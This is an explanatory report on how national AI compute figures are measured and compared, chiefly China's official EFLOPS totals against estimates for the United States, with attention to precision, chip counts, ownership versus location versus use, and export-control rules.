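# Comparing national AI compute figures across countries

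## What a national AI compute figure is

A national AI compute figure measures how much computing power a country has for artificial intelligence. AI compute means the capacity of specialised chips to do the arithmetic used in training and running AI models. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and running the model, called inference, is the shorter calculation behind each answer. Governments, companies and researchers all publish such figures, but the figures rarely measure the same thing.

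Of the two countries with the most AI compute, China and the United States, only China publishes a national total. 闫 (2026) reports in *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* that China's industry ministry put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity, its statistical category for AI compute, at 2,185 EFLOPS as of the end of June 2026. In the United States, private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it by different standards, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. Outside researchers still publish estimated shares for both countries. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

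So anyone who wants the ratio between the two countries has an official total for one, no official figure for the other, and a pair of percentages from a third party. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) concluded that no country had enough data on its own AI compute.

### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once, which is most of what an AI model requires. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as examples. Huawei's Ascend series is the best-known Chinese design. An AI chip of this kind draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

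Large models need thousands of chips working together. Operators pack them into racks (a standard Nvidia rack holds 72) and link the racks into a cluster, a group of chips that can share one job. A data centre is the building or group of buildings that houses the clusters and their power supply and cooling. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster of about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

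A national figure adds up chips across many data centres, but no one could use them all as a single machine. The OECD notes that ten supercomputers are not equivalent to one with their combined performance, because a single workload cannot run across all ten. Two countries with the same total could therefore differ a good deal in the models they can train if one has a few enormous sites and the other has hundreds of small ones.

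### Operations per second, and why precision changes them

The usual measure of a chip's speed is the number of floating-point operations it does per second, written FLOPS or FLOP/s. Each operation is one addition or multiplication. A TFLOPS is a trillion operations per second, a PFLOPS is a thousand TFLOPS, and an EFLOPS is a thousand PFLOPS, or a billion billion operations per second. An A100 does about 300 TFLOPS, so the GPT-4 cluster comes to roughly 7.5 EFLOPS.

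FLOPS is a rate, like horsepower, so it doesn't measure how much work gets done. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model took about 500 trillion trillion operations. China's entire June 2026 capacity, running at its full stated rate, would perform that many in under three days. In practice this would be impossible, because the chips are in different places and most of them are busy.

The rate also depends on precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number in a calculation. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits (FP64), while AI models can work with far fewer, commonly 16 (FP16) or 8 (FP8). As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the speed. The LX2 processor, for example, peaks at 60.3 TFLOPS in FP64, 120.6 in FP32 and 241.2 in FP16 (Dongarra, 2026).

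The spread is wider on chips designed for AI. NVIDIA lists the H100, its main AI chip of the Hopper generation, at 67 TFLOPS in FP64, 1,979 in FP16 and 3,958 in FP8. The FP16 and FP8 figures assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. According to a footnote in an earlier datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), they are half as high without it. Engineers call the lower values "dense", and these are safer to compare.

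| Precision (dense) | Peak of one H100 | Peak of 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 67 TFLOPS | 0.07 EFLOPS |
| FP16 | about 990 TFLOPS | 0.99 EFLOPS |
| FP8 | about 1,980 TFLOPS | 1.98 EFLOPS |

The same thousand chips can therefore be reported as 0.07 or 1.98 EFLOPS, and both numbers would be correct. The Star's headline does not account for this. It relies on an earlier Chinese total, 1,882 EFLOPS from the first half of 2026, which is more than 6,000 times the Chinese performance recorded in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers by a 64-bit test. The article acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable, and that the Chinese total would be between 120 and 230 EFLOPS by the Top500's standard. That correction alone cuts the ratio to somewhere between 400 and 700. Much of the remaining gap probably reflects missing entries, because China has stopped submitting its most advanced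 machines to the list.

### What peak performance leaves out

All these numbers measure peak performance, which is the number of operations per second a chip could do, according to its maker, if all its arithmetic units were always busy. Real workloads fall short of this peak by different amounts on different chips.

Memory is one reason that chips with the same number of operations per second can produce different amounts of output. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and when a language model writes text, the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's essay from Wing VC, describes Nvidia's H200 as the H100's silicon with more and faster memory and no extra operations per second. It reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times the H100's output on Meta's Llama 70B model, although a total in EFLOPS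 counts the two chips as equal.

Chips in a cluster also sit idle while they wait for data from other chips. H100s exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second over Nvidia's own link but at 128 over the standard connection, so a cluster's wiring affects how much of its peak performance is usable. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

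The same hardware can perform differently with different software. In *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, taekim reports that new software made one Nvidia system up to 2.7 times faster within six months at serving the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) write in *InferenceMAX* that hardware improves yearly, while software improves daily. This matters particularly for China because its stock of chips is shifting from Nvidia's towards Huawei's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* ranks Huawei as the leading source of AI compute in China by rated FLOP/s, but warns that the rating "may not reflect real-world performance".

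"Utilisation" has more than one meaning. The Chinese ministry reported a utilisation rate of 71.4% for the country's computing facilities in its June 2026 data. Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts the average power use of large AI sites at 60–80% of capacity, with idle time and maintenance accounting for the rest. Neither percentage measures how close a busy chip comes to its peak, so multiplying 2,185 EFLOPS by 0.714 would not give China's real AI compute.

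Peak performance remains the common unit mainly because chipmakers publish it for nearly every chip. The OECD's expert group found that AI compute was too complex for any single unit to capture fully. When both countries' figures are peaks, some of the gap between peak and actual performance cancels out, but only to the extent that the two countries run similar chips with similar software.

### The H100-equivalent

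Researchers often convert EFLOPS into something easier to picture. An H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses compute as the number of H100 chips with the same peak performance. At dense FP16 the conversion takes one line:

1 EFLOPS = 1,000 PFLOPS; 1,000 ÷ 0.99 PFLOPS per H100 ≈ 1,010, or about 1,000 H100e.

China's 2,185 EFLOPS is then about 2.2 million H100e, if the ministry's figure is a dense FP16 peak throughout. Not all publishers define H100e the same way. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses peak 8-bit operations, which gives a different result for any chip whose speedup from 16-bit to 8-bit operations differs from the H100's.

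### Four kinds of public figure

Official national totals, which governments calculate by their own methods and publish, are the simplest to quote. A ministry official announced China's latest total, 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, at a press conference in Beijing (周 and 赵, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*). Official bodies can disagree. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), the head of China's National Institute of Data Development gave a total of 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) for the end of June, about 10% above the ministry's figure for the same date.

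Other governments publish only what their public programmes buy or fund, usually for researchers. The OECD lists the United States' National AI Research Resource and a Canadian research infrastructure strategy among such efforts. These figures can be exact because the purchases are recorded. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, contains about 44,500 AMD chips. However, these figures are nearly useless as a guide to national capacity in a country where industry does most of the buying. Amazon, for example, said it would have a million of its Trainium2 chips online by the end of 2025.

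Company disclosures come from earnings reports, investor calls and speeches. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because, You et al. explain, he had counted each of the two pieces of silicon in a package as a GPU. For most chips and periods, companies disclose no sales volumes, and a seller's worldwide total does not show which countries the chips went to.

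Outside estimates fill the gaps by combining company statements with customs records, analysts' reports, building permits and satellite images. Careful estimates include a range, which may be wide. For example, Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of compute were smuggled into China through 2025. Governments also use outside estimates. Staff at the US Federal Reserve used Epoch AI's data to chart AI computing capacity, and noted that the Chinese values are lower bounds (Federal Reserve, 2026).

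In all four kinds of figure, installed capacity means chips in place and able to run, while announced capacity is a plan. Chips that have been sold but not yet switched on fall somewhere in between. China aims for 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026), nearly four times what China reported for September 2026. Plans can be scaled back, as when the developer Crusoe cut one Texas data centre from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Comparing planned capacity with installed capacity can also mislead. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, to reach about 2,000 EFLOPS, almost as much as China's June total, but that estimate describes the site as planned, and Epoch AI does not state how precise it is.

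### Totals without parts, and parts without a total

China publishes a national compute total, but the ministry says little about which sites, chips and owners make it up. The common complaint that China discloses little about its compute could also fit the United States, for the opposite reason that it publishes parts without a total. Some details about China are public. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) mentions 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each, and the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives 65.51 EFLOPS for the province at the end of 2025. The ministry presumably holds far more data, since it has announced that it now monitors computing power across the whole country, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

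The United States has compute figures for some individual sites but no national total. Permits, satellite images and company statements reveal individual sites in some detail. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted about 2.5 million H100e in 13 large American data centres in late 2025, but no agency adds up the compute in the rest of the country.

Outsiders cannot check a total published without its parts, so they cannot tell whether it includes obsolete chips or counts some twice. When only parts are published, outsiders can check each one, but the sum is only a minimum. Dividing one kind of figure by the other can therefore mislead. China's National Data Administration reported 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That is about 1.6 million H100e. Comparing it with the 13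 American sites gives an American lead of 1.6 to 1, but that ratio leaves out most American compute. Epoch AI's shares imply a lead of about 7 to 1.

### Who uses the comparisons

The most immediate use of national AI compute figures is in judging export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the debate over whether the restrictions work is partly about quantities. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that smuggling probably happens on a scale that significantly undermines the controls. Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled compute, 660,000 H100e, would be about a third of all China's AI compute. Its low estimate is less than half the middle one, and would change the case for tighter enforcement. An official who believed, because of a counting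 error, that the American lead was 1.6 to 1 might conclude that the controls had failed and either abandon them or tighten them sharply.

Industrial policy has the same weakness, because governments use these comparisons to decide how much capacity to subsidise and which countries to measure themselves against. A planner who relied on the Top500 list in November 2022 would have seen the United States with 44% of the listed performance, Japan with 13% and China with 11%, and might have mistaken Japan for the United States' nearest competitor in AI.

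An international agreement to limit each side's compute would need a starting count that both sides accept. If one country's count were a full official total and the other's included only the sites that outsiders had found, equal limits would leave the second country with extra capacity that the agreement didn't cover.

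## Choosing what to compare: location, ownership or use

An AI chip, its owner and its user are often in different countries. "A country's compute" can therefore mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own, or the chips its developers can use. Many published comparisons don't specify which definition they use.

A count by location includes every chip inside a country's borders, whoever owns it. It suits questions about physical control, such as how much electricity the chips need, or whether a government could inspect or seize them. The United States is far ahead of any other country by this definition. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

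A count by ownership includes the chips of companies headquartered in the country, including chips located abroad. Owners choose their customers and collect the rent, and their home government can regulate them wherever the data centre is. Ownership figures are therefore useful for identifying who profits from AI infrastructure and which government has leverage over it.

A count by use includes all the capacity on which a country's developers can run their work, whether they own or rent it, at home or abroad. The user here is the company that runs the job, not the person who types a question into a chatbot. Counting by use is the right way to estimate how large a model a country's developers could train, which is what people usually want to know when they ask who is ahead in AI. Use is also the hardest of the three to measure, because rental contracts are private. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute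 Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using rented compute unless it can see into cloud providers' operations.

### A rented cluster in Malaysia

Chinese companies have rented a lot of computing power in Southeast Asia. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes a Malaysian deal by ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, as part of a wider effort to build capacity overseas while buying chips where it can.

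As a simplified example of how to count such a deal, suppose an American cloud company owns 10,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre and rents them all to a Chinese developer.

| Definition | Malaysia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Ownership | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Use | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

All three rows are correct. A Malaysian official planning the electricity grid needs the location row, because the chips draw Malaysian power whoever rents them. An American official who wants to know which chips a US company could switch off needs the ownership row. Someone trying to predict the size of the next Chinese model needs the use row, because counting only chips in China would miss the whole cluster.

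The three counts also change at different speeds. If the Chinese developer gives up half the chips and an American developer rents them, 5,000 H100s move from China to the United States in the count by use, while the counts by location and ownership stay the same. A figure for use therefore needs a more exact date than a figure for location.

The date matters especially here because US law on such rentals has just changed. Tom's Hardware reported that, under the earlier rules, Chinese companies could legally lease chips abroad if a compliant third party owned and managed them. A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

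The rule uses all three definitions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or their subsidiaries. This part of the rule depends on use. It applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the precision in bits. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, and the cluster in the example is 13 times the threshold.

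Another part depends on location and ownership. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. The American cloud company in the example might therefore not need a licence for Malaysia but still need one because of its Chinese customer. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence.

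Estimates of Chinese use from before the rule could soon be out of date. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. These reports don't show how much capacity Chinese developers have lost, and some operators may still get licences.

Chinese companies can also use chips inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. These data centres would be American by location but Chinese by ownership and use. A Chinese company could also rent from an American cloud provider's data centre in the United States, and then only the use would be Chinese. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would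 let BIS restrict both foreign and domestic rentals by treating remote access as an export. Carnegie warns that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent in the United States instead. That shift would raise the American total by location, even though Chinese developers were using the added chips.

### Who owns the chips

The most detailed public estimates of ownership come from Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners explorer, which covers 2022 through 2025. Epoch AI begins with estimates of how many chips each major designer has sold, taken from company earnings statements, analysts and press reports. It then divides the chips among owners, relying mainly on analysts' estimates of who owns what, company statements and financial disclosures.

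Epoch AI gives the totals in H100e at dense 8-bit precision, so each of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100e. Many inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, drawing each input from a plausible range. It publishes the median result as its headline number, with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

By this method, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. These companies are called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. An Epoch AI newsletter gives their share as about two-thirds, up from about 60%, without explaining the difference, so the 71% is approximate.

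Google owned around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies, meaning private and state-owned companies based in mainland China, together owned just over 5%. According to Epoch AI, this was less than the share of any one of the top American hyperscalers, and smaller than the Chinese share in earlier years.

Dividing 71% by 5% gives an American lead of about 14 to 1. The American figure leaves out some American owners, such as the cloud company CoreWeave, but the Chinese figure has larger gaps in proportion to its size. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and covers chips from only five designers, of which Huawei is the only Chinese one.

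Smuggling alone could considerably reduce the ratio of the five hyperscalers' compute to that of Chinese companies. If Google's 5 million H100e are a quarter of the world total, that total is about 20 million, of which the hyperscalers have about 14 million and Chinese companies a little over 1 million. Adding Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled compute, 660,000 H100e, brings the Chinese figure to about 1.7 million and the ratio to about 8 to 1. The ratio would be about 11 to 1 with the low estimate and 5 to 1 with the high one.

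Epoch AI argues that smuggling is unlikely to close much of the gap. This seems right in absolute terms, since even the high estimate of 1.6 million H100e is only about an eighth of the gap. But smuggled chips change the ratio a lot because the Chinese total is small without them, so anyone who quotes the 5% should also mention that it excludes them.

The estimates have other limits. Vendors record a sale when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, so some chips counted at the end of 2025 were probably not yet running. Epoch AI informally assigns data centres with several owners to the technology company involved. It also leaves a significant minority of compute in an "Other" category, without a full breakdown by company or country.

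The explorer does not cover location. Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China, but American hyperscalers often build abroad, so the 71% is not the share of compute located in the United States. Epoch AI's separate estimate by location gives China about 10%, roughly twice its share by ownership. Smuggled chips probably explain much of that difference.

### Who uses them

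Ownership is a poor guide to which developers have access to the most compute. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's leading AI developers, rent nearly all of their compute, which the explorer counts under the cloud companies that provide it.

Epoch AI publishes separate estimates of the compute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI use for research, training and inference. It bases these estimates on the developers' statements about power capacity where it can, along with financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own analysis of large data centres. All five developers belong to American companies, so the estimates cannot be used to calculate a ratio between the United States and China.

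In *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the American lead in compute at about 10 to 1 for the five largest developers on each side and about 8 to 1 for use across each country.

Both ratios can be correct. The ratio for the largest developers leaves out everyone else who uses AI chips, including smaller companies, universities and businesses that run AI in their own products. For the national ratio to be lower, the American lead must be smaller among these other users than among the top five.

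The two ratios also show how concentrated each country's compute is. Let *a* be the share of American use that belongs to the five largest American developers, and *c* the equivalent share for China. Then:

10 = 8 × *a* ÷ *c*, so *a* ÷ *c* = 1.25

The top five in the United States thus account for a share of national use about 25% larger than the top five in China do. The figure is approximate because both published ratios are rounded. Suppose, for illustration, that the share is 40% in the United States and 32% in China. For every 100 units of compute China uses, the United States would use 800. The American top five would have 320 units against 32 for China's, or 10 to 1, and everyone else would have 480 against 68, or about 7 to 1.

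The other users are too numerous to ignore, since Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier developers, although it expects their share to grow. Google and Meta, for example, also use AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. If the largest developers came to use nearly all the compute in both countries, the two ratios would converge.

The ratio between the largest developers is the one to use when comparing which country can train the most capable model, because training needs a great deal of compute under one company's control. The national ratio is better for comparing how widely businesses and public services could use AI. The two ratios describe different groups of users, so presenting the fall from 10 to 8 as a sign that China was catching up would be misleading.

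### Counting places where chips are available

For most countries there are no usable estimates of the quantity of chips by any of the three definitions. The OECD instead records where customers can rent AI chips from public cloud services. Its method has four steps:

1. Query the public software interfaces of seven cloud providers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba) for their "availability zones". A zone is the smallest location that a customer can select, and may contain several data centres.
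2. List the chips on offer in each zone.
3. Put each zone in a tier according to the best chip it offers. Tier 1 chips can train models, Tier 2 chips can fine-tune them (adjust an existing model with further training), and Tier 3 chips can only run them. Zones without suitable chips are recorded separately.
4. Count the zones in each tier by country, and calculate each tier's share of the country's zones.

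A count of cloud zones measures location, because a zone belongs to the country where it is, whichever company runs it. It shows where chips are available but not how many there are, because the providers don't disclose the number in each zone. A zone with a handful of Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020, counts the same as one with 50,000 of Nvidia's much faster B300s.

The shares can mislead readers about how much compute a country has. A country whose only zone offers H100s would score 100% for Tier 1, while a country with 80 zones, half of them in Tier 1, would score 50% despite almost certainly having more compute.

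The data leave out chips that nobody rents out through a public cloud. Meta has no cloud business, so its data centres add nothing to the American count. The OECD plans to add Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave but has not yet, which leaves gaps in both the Chinese and American counts. A start-up in Kenya or Chile can use the data to check whether it could rent a training chip in its own country, but the data cannot show how far the United States is ahead of China.

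The OECD developed the approach with Oxford University's consultancy arm, and Oxford researchers have used similar data to study the "compute divide", the gap between countries with AI infrastructure and those without. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) sorts countries by whether their cloud regions offer chips suited to training, only chips better suited to inference, or neither. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by the same researchers, also looks at the nationality of the cloud providers and chip designers. A country can rank high by location and still depend on American companies for all of its public AI compute.

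The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* compares data centre capacity in rich and poor countries. Unlike a count of zones, capacity gives some idea of scale. But data centres also house ordinary servers for websites and business software, so a country could have a lot of capacity and very few AI chips.

### A procedure for choosing

Before looking up any numbers, an analyst can avoid most of these errors in three steps:

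1. **Write the question in one sentence.** "Who has more compute?" is too vague. "How much compute could Chinese developers use for training at the end of 2026?" is specific enough.
2. **Pick the definition that answers it.** Questions about territory, electricity or inspection need location. Questions about profit or corporate control need ownership, and questions about what developers can build need use.
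3. **Check what each side of the comparison counts.** If one side uses a different definition from the other, reject the ratio or rebuild it.

Some comparisons fail at the third step because they don't specify whether they count compute by location, ownership or use. Freedom Frequency's November 2026 essay *America and China* puts American compute capacity at "roughly seven times" China's. That is close to the ratio by location from Epoch AI's data, and not far from the Institute for Progress's ratio for national use. Readers can't tell which of these the figure measures, so it can't support a claim about either.

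Other comparisons state their definitions but use a different one for each country. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States (a count by location) with the total compute available to Chinese firms (a count by use).

| American lead | What the American side counts | What the Chinese side counts | Source and date |
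|---|---|---|---|
| about 7 to 1 | chips in the United States | chips in China | Epoch AI, chips added since 2022 |
| about 14 to 1 | chips that five hyperscalers own | chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips | calculated from Epoch AI, end of 2025 |
| about 10 to 1 | use by the five largest developers | use by the five largest developers | Institute for Progress, 2026 |
| about 8 to 1 | use across the country | use across the country | Institute for Progress, 2026 |
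| 7 to 1 | chips in the United States | compute available to Chinese firms | Rhodium Group, peak in 2027 if Washington takes a transactional approach |

The mismatch in the last row can distort the ratio in both directions. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Texas count for both countries, while chips that an American developer uses in Malaysia count for neither. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute on its soil and Chinese firms can use 20, including 5 they rent in Texas. The mixed ratio is 5 to 1. If both countries are counted by use, American developers have at most 95 units at home. Another 15 abroad would bring their total to as much as 110 and the ratio to as much as 5.5 to 1.

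The overlap could become much larger in Rhodium Group's transactional scenario, in which Washington channels Chinese demand for rented compute through American hyperscalers. The lead then falls from 7:1 in 2027 to 5:1 or 3:1 by 2030, depending on how many chips China can make. The more of the capacity China rents is in the United States, the more chips would count toward both countries' totals. Before using the forecast to compare the compute available to each country's developers, an analyst would have to subtract Chinese rentals from the American total and add the compute that American developers use abroad.

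## What China publishes and what it leaves out

Two Chinese government bodies publish national totals for AI compute. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) usually announces its total each quarter at a press conference. The National Data Administration (NDA), which oversees data policy, gives its total in annual reports and speeches. Both totals cover computing facilities located in China, so they exclude chips that Chinese developers rent abroad.

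| Date | AI compute in EFLOPS | Issued by | Precision stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | MIIT | none |
| March 2025 | 748 | MIIT | none |
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | FP16 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | NDA | none |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | FP16 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | none |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | NDA | FP16 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT | none |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | MIIT | none |

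### The jump from 90 to 748

The first two rows almost certainly belong to different series. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) gives the ministry's figures for the end of 2024 as 90 EFLOPS of AI compute out of 280 EFLOPS of total computing power. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) gives the ministry's figure for the first quarter of 2025 as 748 EFLOPS. Treating these figures as one series would imply that China's AI compute grew by 731% in three months and by 1,667% over the whole of 2025, from 90 to 1,590 EFLOPS.

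China could not have installed hardware that fast. The market research company IDC estimates that China's market took just over 2.7 million accelerator cards in 2024, according to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025). CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a state research institute that works closely with the ministry. The 2024 total averages about 675,000 cards a quarter, so each card would have needed about 0.97 PFLOPS to add the missing 658 EFLOPS. That is roughly the dense FP16 speed of an H100, which American export controls keep out of China. The H20, the main chip Nvidia could legally sell there in 2024, reaches about 0.15 PFLOPS.

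A change in how the ministry measures compute explains the jump much better. Its older totals seem to be in FP32 and its newer ones in FP16, and the same chips have a higher total in FP16. Neither news report states a precision, but several pieces of indirect evidence support this explanation.

CAICT's own notes are the most direct evidence on precision. Its *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025) labels the ministry's total for all computing power at the end of 2023, 230 EFLOPS, as FP32. The 280 EFLOPS reported a year later is 22% higher, so it plausibly belongs to the same series. By November 2025, CAICT was labelling the June 2025 figure of 788 EFLOPS as FP16.

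The government's old target also fits the old series. A 2023 action plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set a goal of more than 300 EFLOPS of total compute by 2025, with AI compute making up 35%, or about 105 EFLOPS. AI compute of 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 was on track to meet that goal, while 748 EFLOPS three months later would have been seven times the goal. IDC's estimate for 2024, which 谷 reports as 725 EFLOPS, suggests that most of the 748 existed before the supposed jump.

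The change in precision may not explain the whole increase. The new figure is 8.3 times the old one. Moving from FP32 to FP16 doubles the speed of some chips but multiplies an H100's standard FP32 speed by about 15, so a mix of chips could plausibly give 8.3. However, CAICT's estimate of AI compute for the end of 2023 was already 289 EFLOPS at FP32, about three times the ministry's figure for a year later, so the ministry may also have widened its count.

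If real growth in the first quarter of 2025 was between 5% (the rate in the following quarter) and 20% (slightly above the quarterly rates in 2026), the end-2024 value on the new basis would be roughly 620 to 710 EFLOPS. Growth over 2025 would then be 2.2-fold to 2.6-fold, instead of nearly 18-fold.

Some articles mix the two series. People's Posts and Telecommunications News describes the 748 EFLOPS as 35% of the country's total computing power, which would put that total at about 2,140 EFLOPS, up from 280 EFLOPS a quarter earlier. The article also gives 215.5 EFLOPS for China's eight national computing hubs, the regions where the government concentrates data centres. AI compute makes up 80.8% of that, or 174 EFLOPS, which is nearly twice the old national figure and less than a quarter of the new one. Yet a year later the hubs held more than 80% of China's AI compute, according to CGTN (2026).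 The figure for the hubs doesn't fit either series and is best left out of both.

### Growth since the break

The ministry's figures from March 2025 onwards are at least roughly comparable with one another. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reports the June 2025 figure of 788 EFLOPS from a vice minister's speech. China Daily gives the ministry's growth rate for the following year as 177%, which matches the rise from 788 to 2,185 EFLOPS. So the ministry compared two values from the new series and didn't inflate its growth rate by comparing across the break.

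The growth rates also reveal a value that is missing from the table. 周 and 赵 report that the September 2026 total was 146% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. With that value added, the quarterly changes are:

| Quarter | EFLOPS at start | EFLOPS at end | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 748 | 788 | 5% |
| July–September 2025 | 788 | 1,054 | 34% |
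| October–December 2025 | 1,054 | 1,590 | 51% |
| January–March 2026 | 1,590 | 1,882 | 18% |
| April–June 2026 | 1,882 | 2,185 | 16% |
| July–September 2026 | 2,185 | 2,592 | 19% |

China's reported AI compute doubled in the second half of 2025. The growth may be real, or one of the agencies may have started counting facilities it had previously missed. The published data are not enough to tell which, so the 177% is best read as an upper estimate of growth in hardware.

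The 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS looks modest beside these rates. Reaching it by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 44% a year from the 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, or about 37% a year from the September 2026 total. TechNode reports that the plan also calls for clusters of 100,000 or more accelerator cards and 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure, a category much wider than AI chips.

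### Two agencies and two totals

The July 2026 figure of 2,450 EFLOPS comes from the NDA, though some commentators have added it to the ministry's series. *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) reports that an NDA official announced it at a conference on 29 August. Placing it between the ministry's June and September values makes China's AI compute appear to grow by 12% in July and then by only 6% in the next two months. Most of that slowdown comes from switching between agencies.

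The ministry's and the NDA's figures agreed in the spring. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the ministry's March figure, and CGTN reports 1.88 million PFLOPS (1,880 EFLOPS) at FP16 from a conference session where the NDA's head spoke. The two official totals for June differ by 10%, and neither body has explained why.

In March, the NDA's national monitoring platform was connected to 1.37 million PFLOPS, or 72% of the total. By July, the monitored part had grown only to 1.45 million, while the total had grown to 2.45 million, so the share fell to 59%. The unmonitored part doubled in those four months, from about 510,000 to 1 million PFLOPS. It deserves the least confidence, because the NDA must get that figure from some other source, such as returns from companies or local governments, and hasn't published which.

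### How CAICT estimates the total

CAICT publishes its own estimates, which cover the rest of the world as well. Its method for AI compute is a sum over six years of sales:

AI compute = sum, over the last six years, of (AI servers shipped in the year × average performance of an AI server in that year)

CAICT treats ordinary servers the same way, takes supercomputer data from public rankings and manufacturers, and converts everything to FP32. China's total for 2023 was 435 EFLOPS, of which AI servers provided 289, ordinary servers 140 and supercomputers 5. The AI figure counts 1.14 million servers shipped over six years, so the average server contributed about 254 TFLOPS.

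The same CAICT blue book reports both this 435 EFLOPS and the ministry's 230 EFLOPS, for the same date and at the same precision. CAICT labels the first "equipment" and the second "infrastructure". The equipment figure covers servers that manufacturers have shipped, including any that a company keeps in its own office or has not yet plugged in, while the infrastructure figure covers computing facilities.

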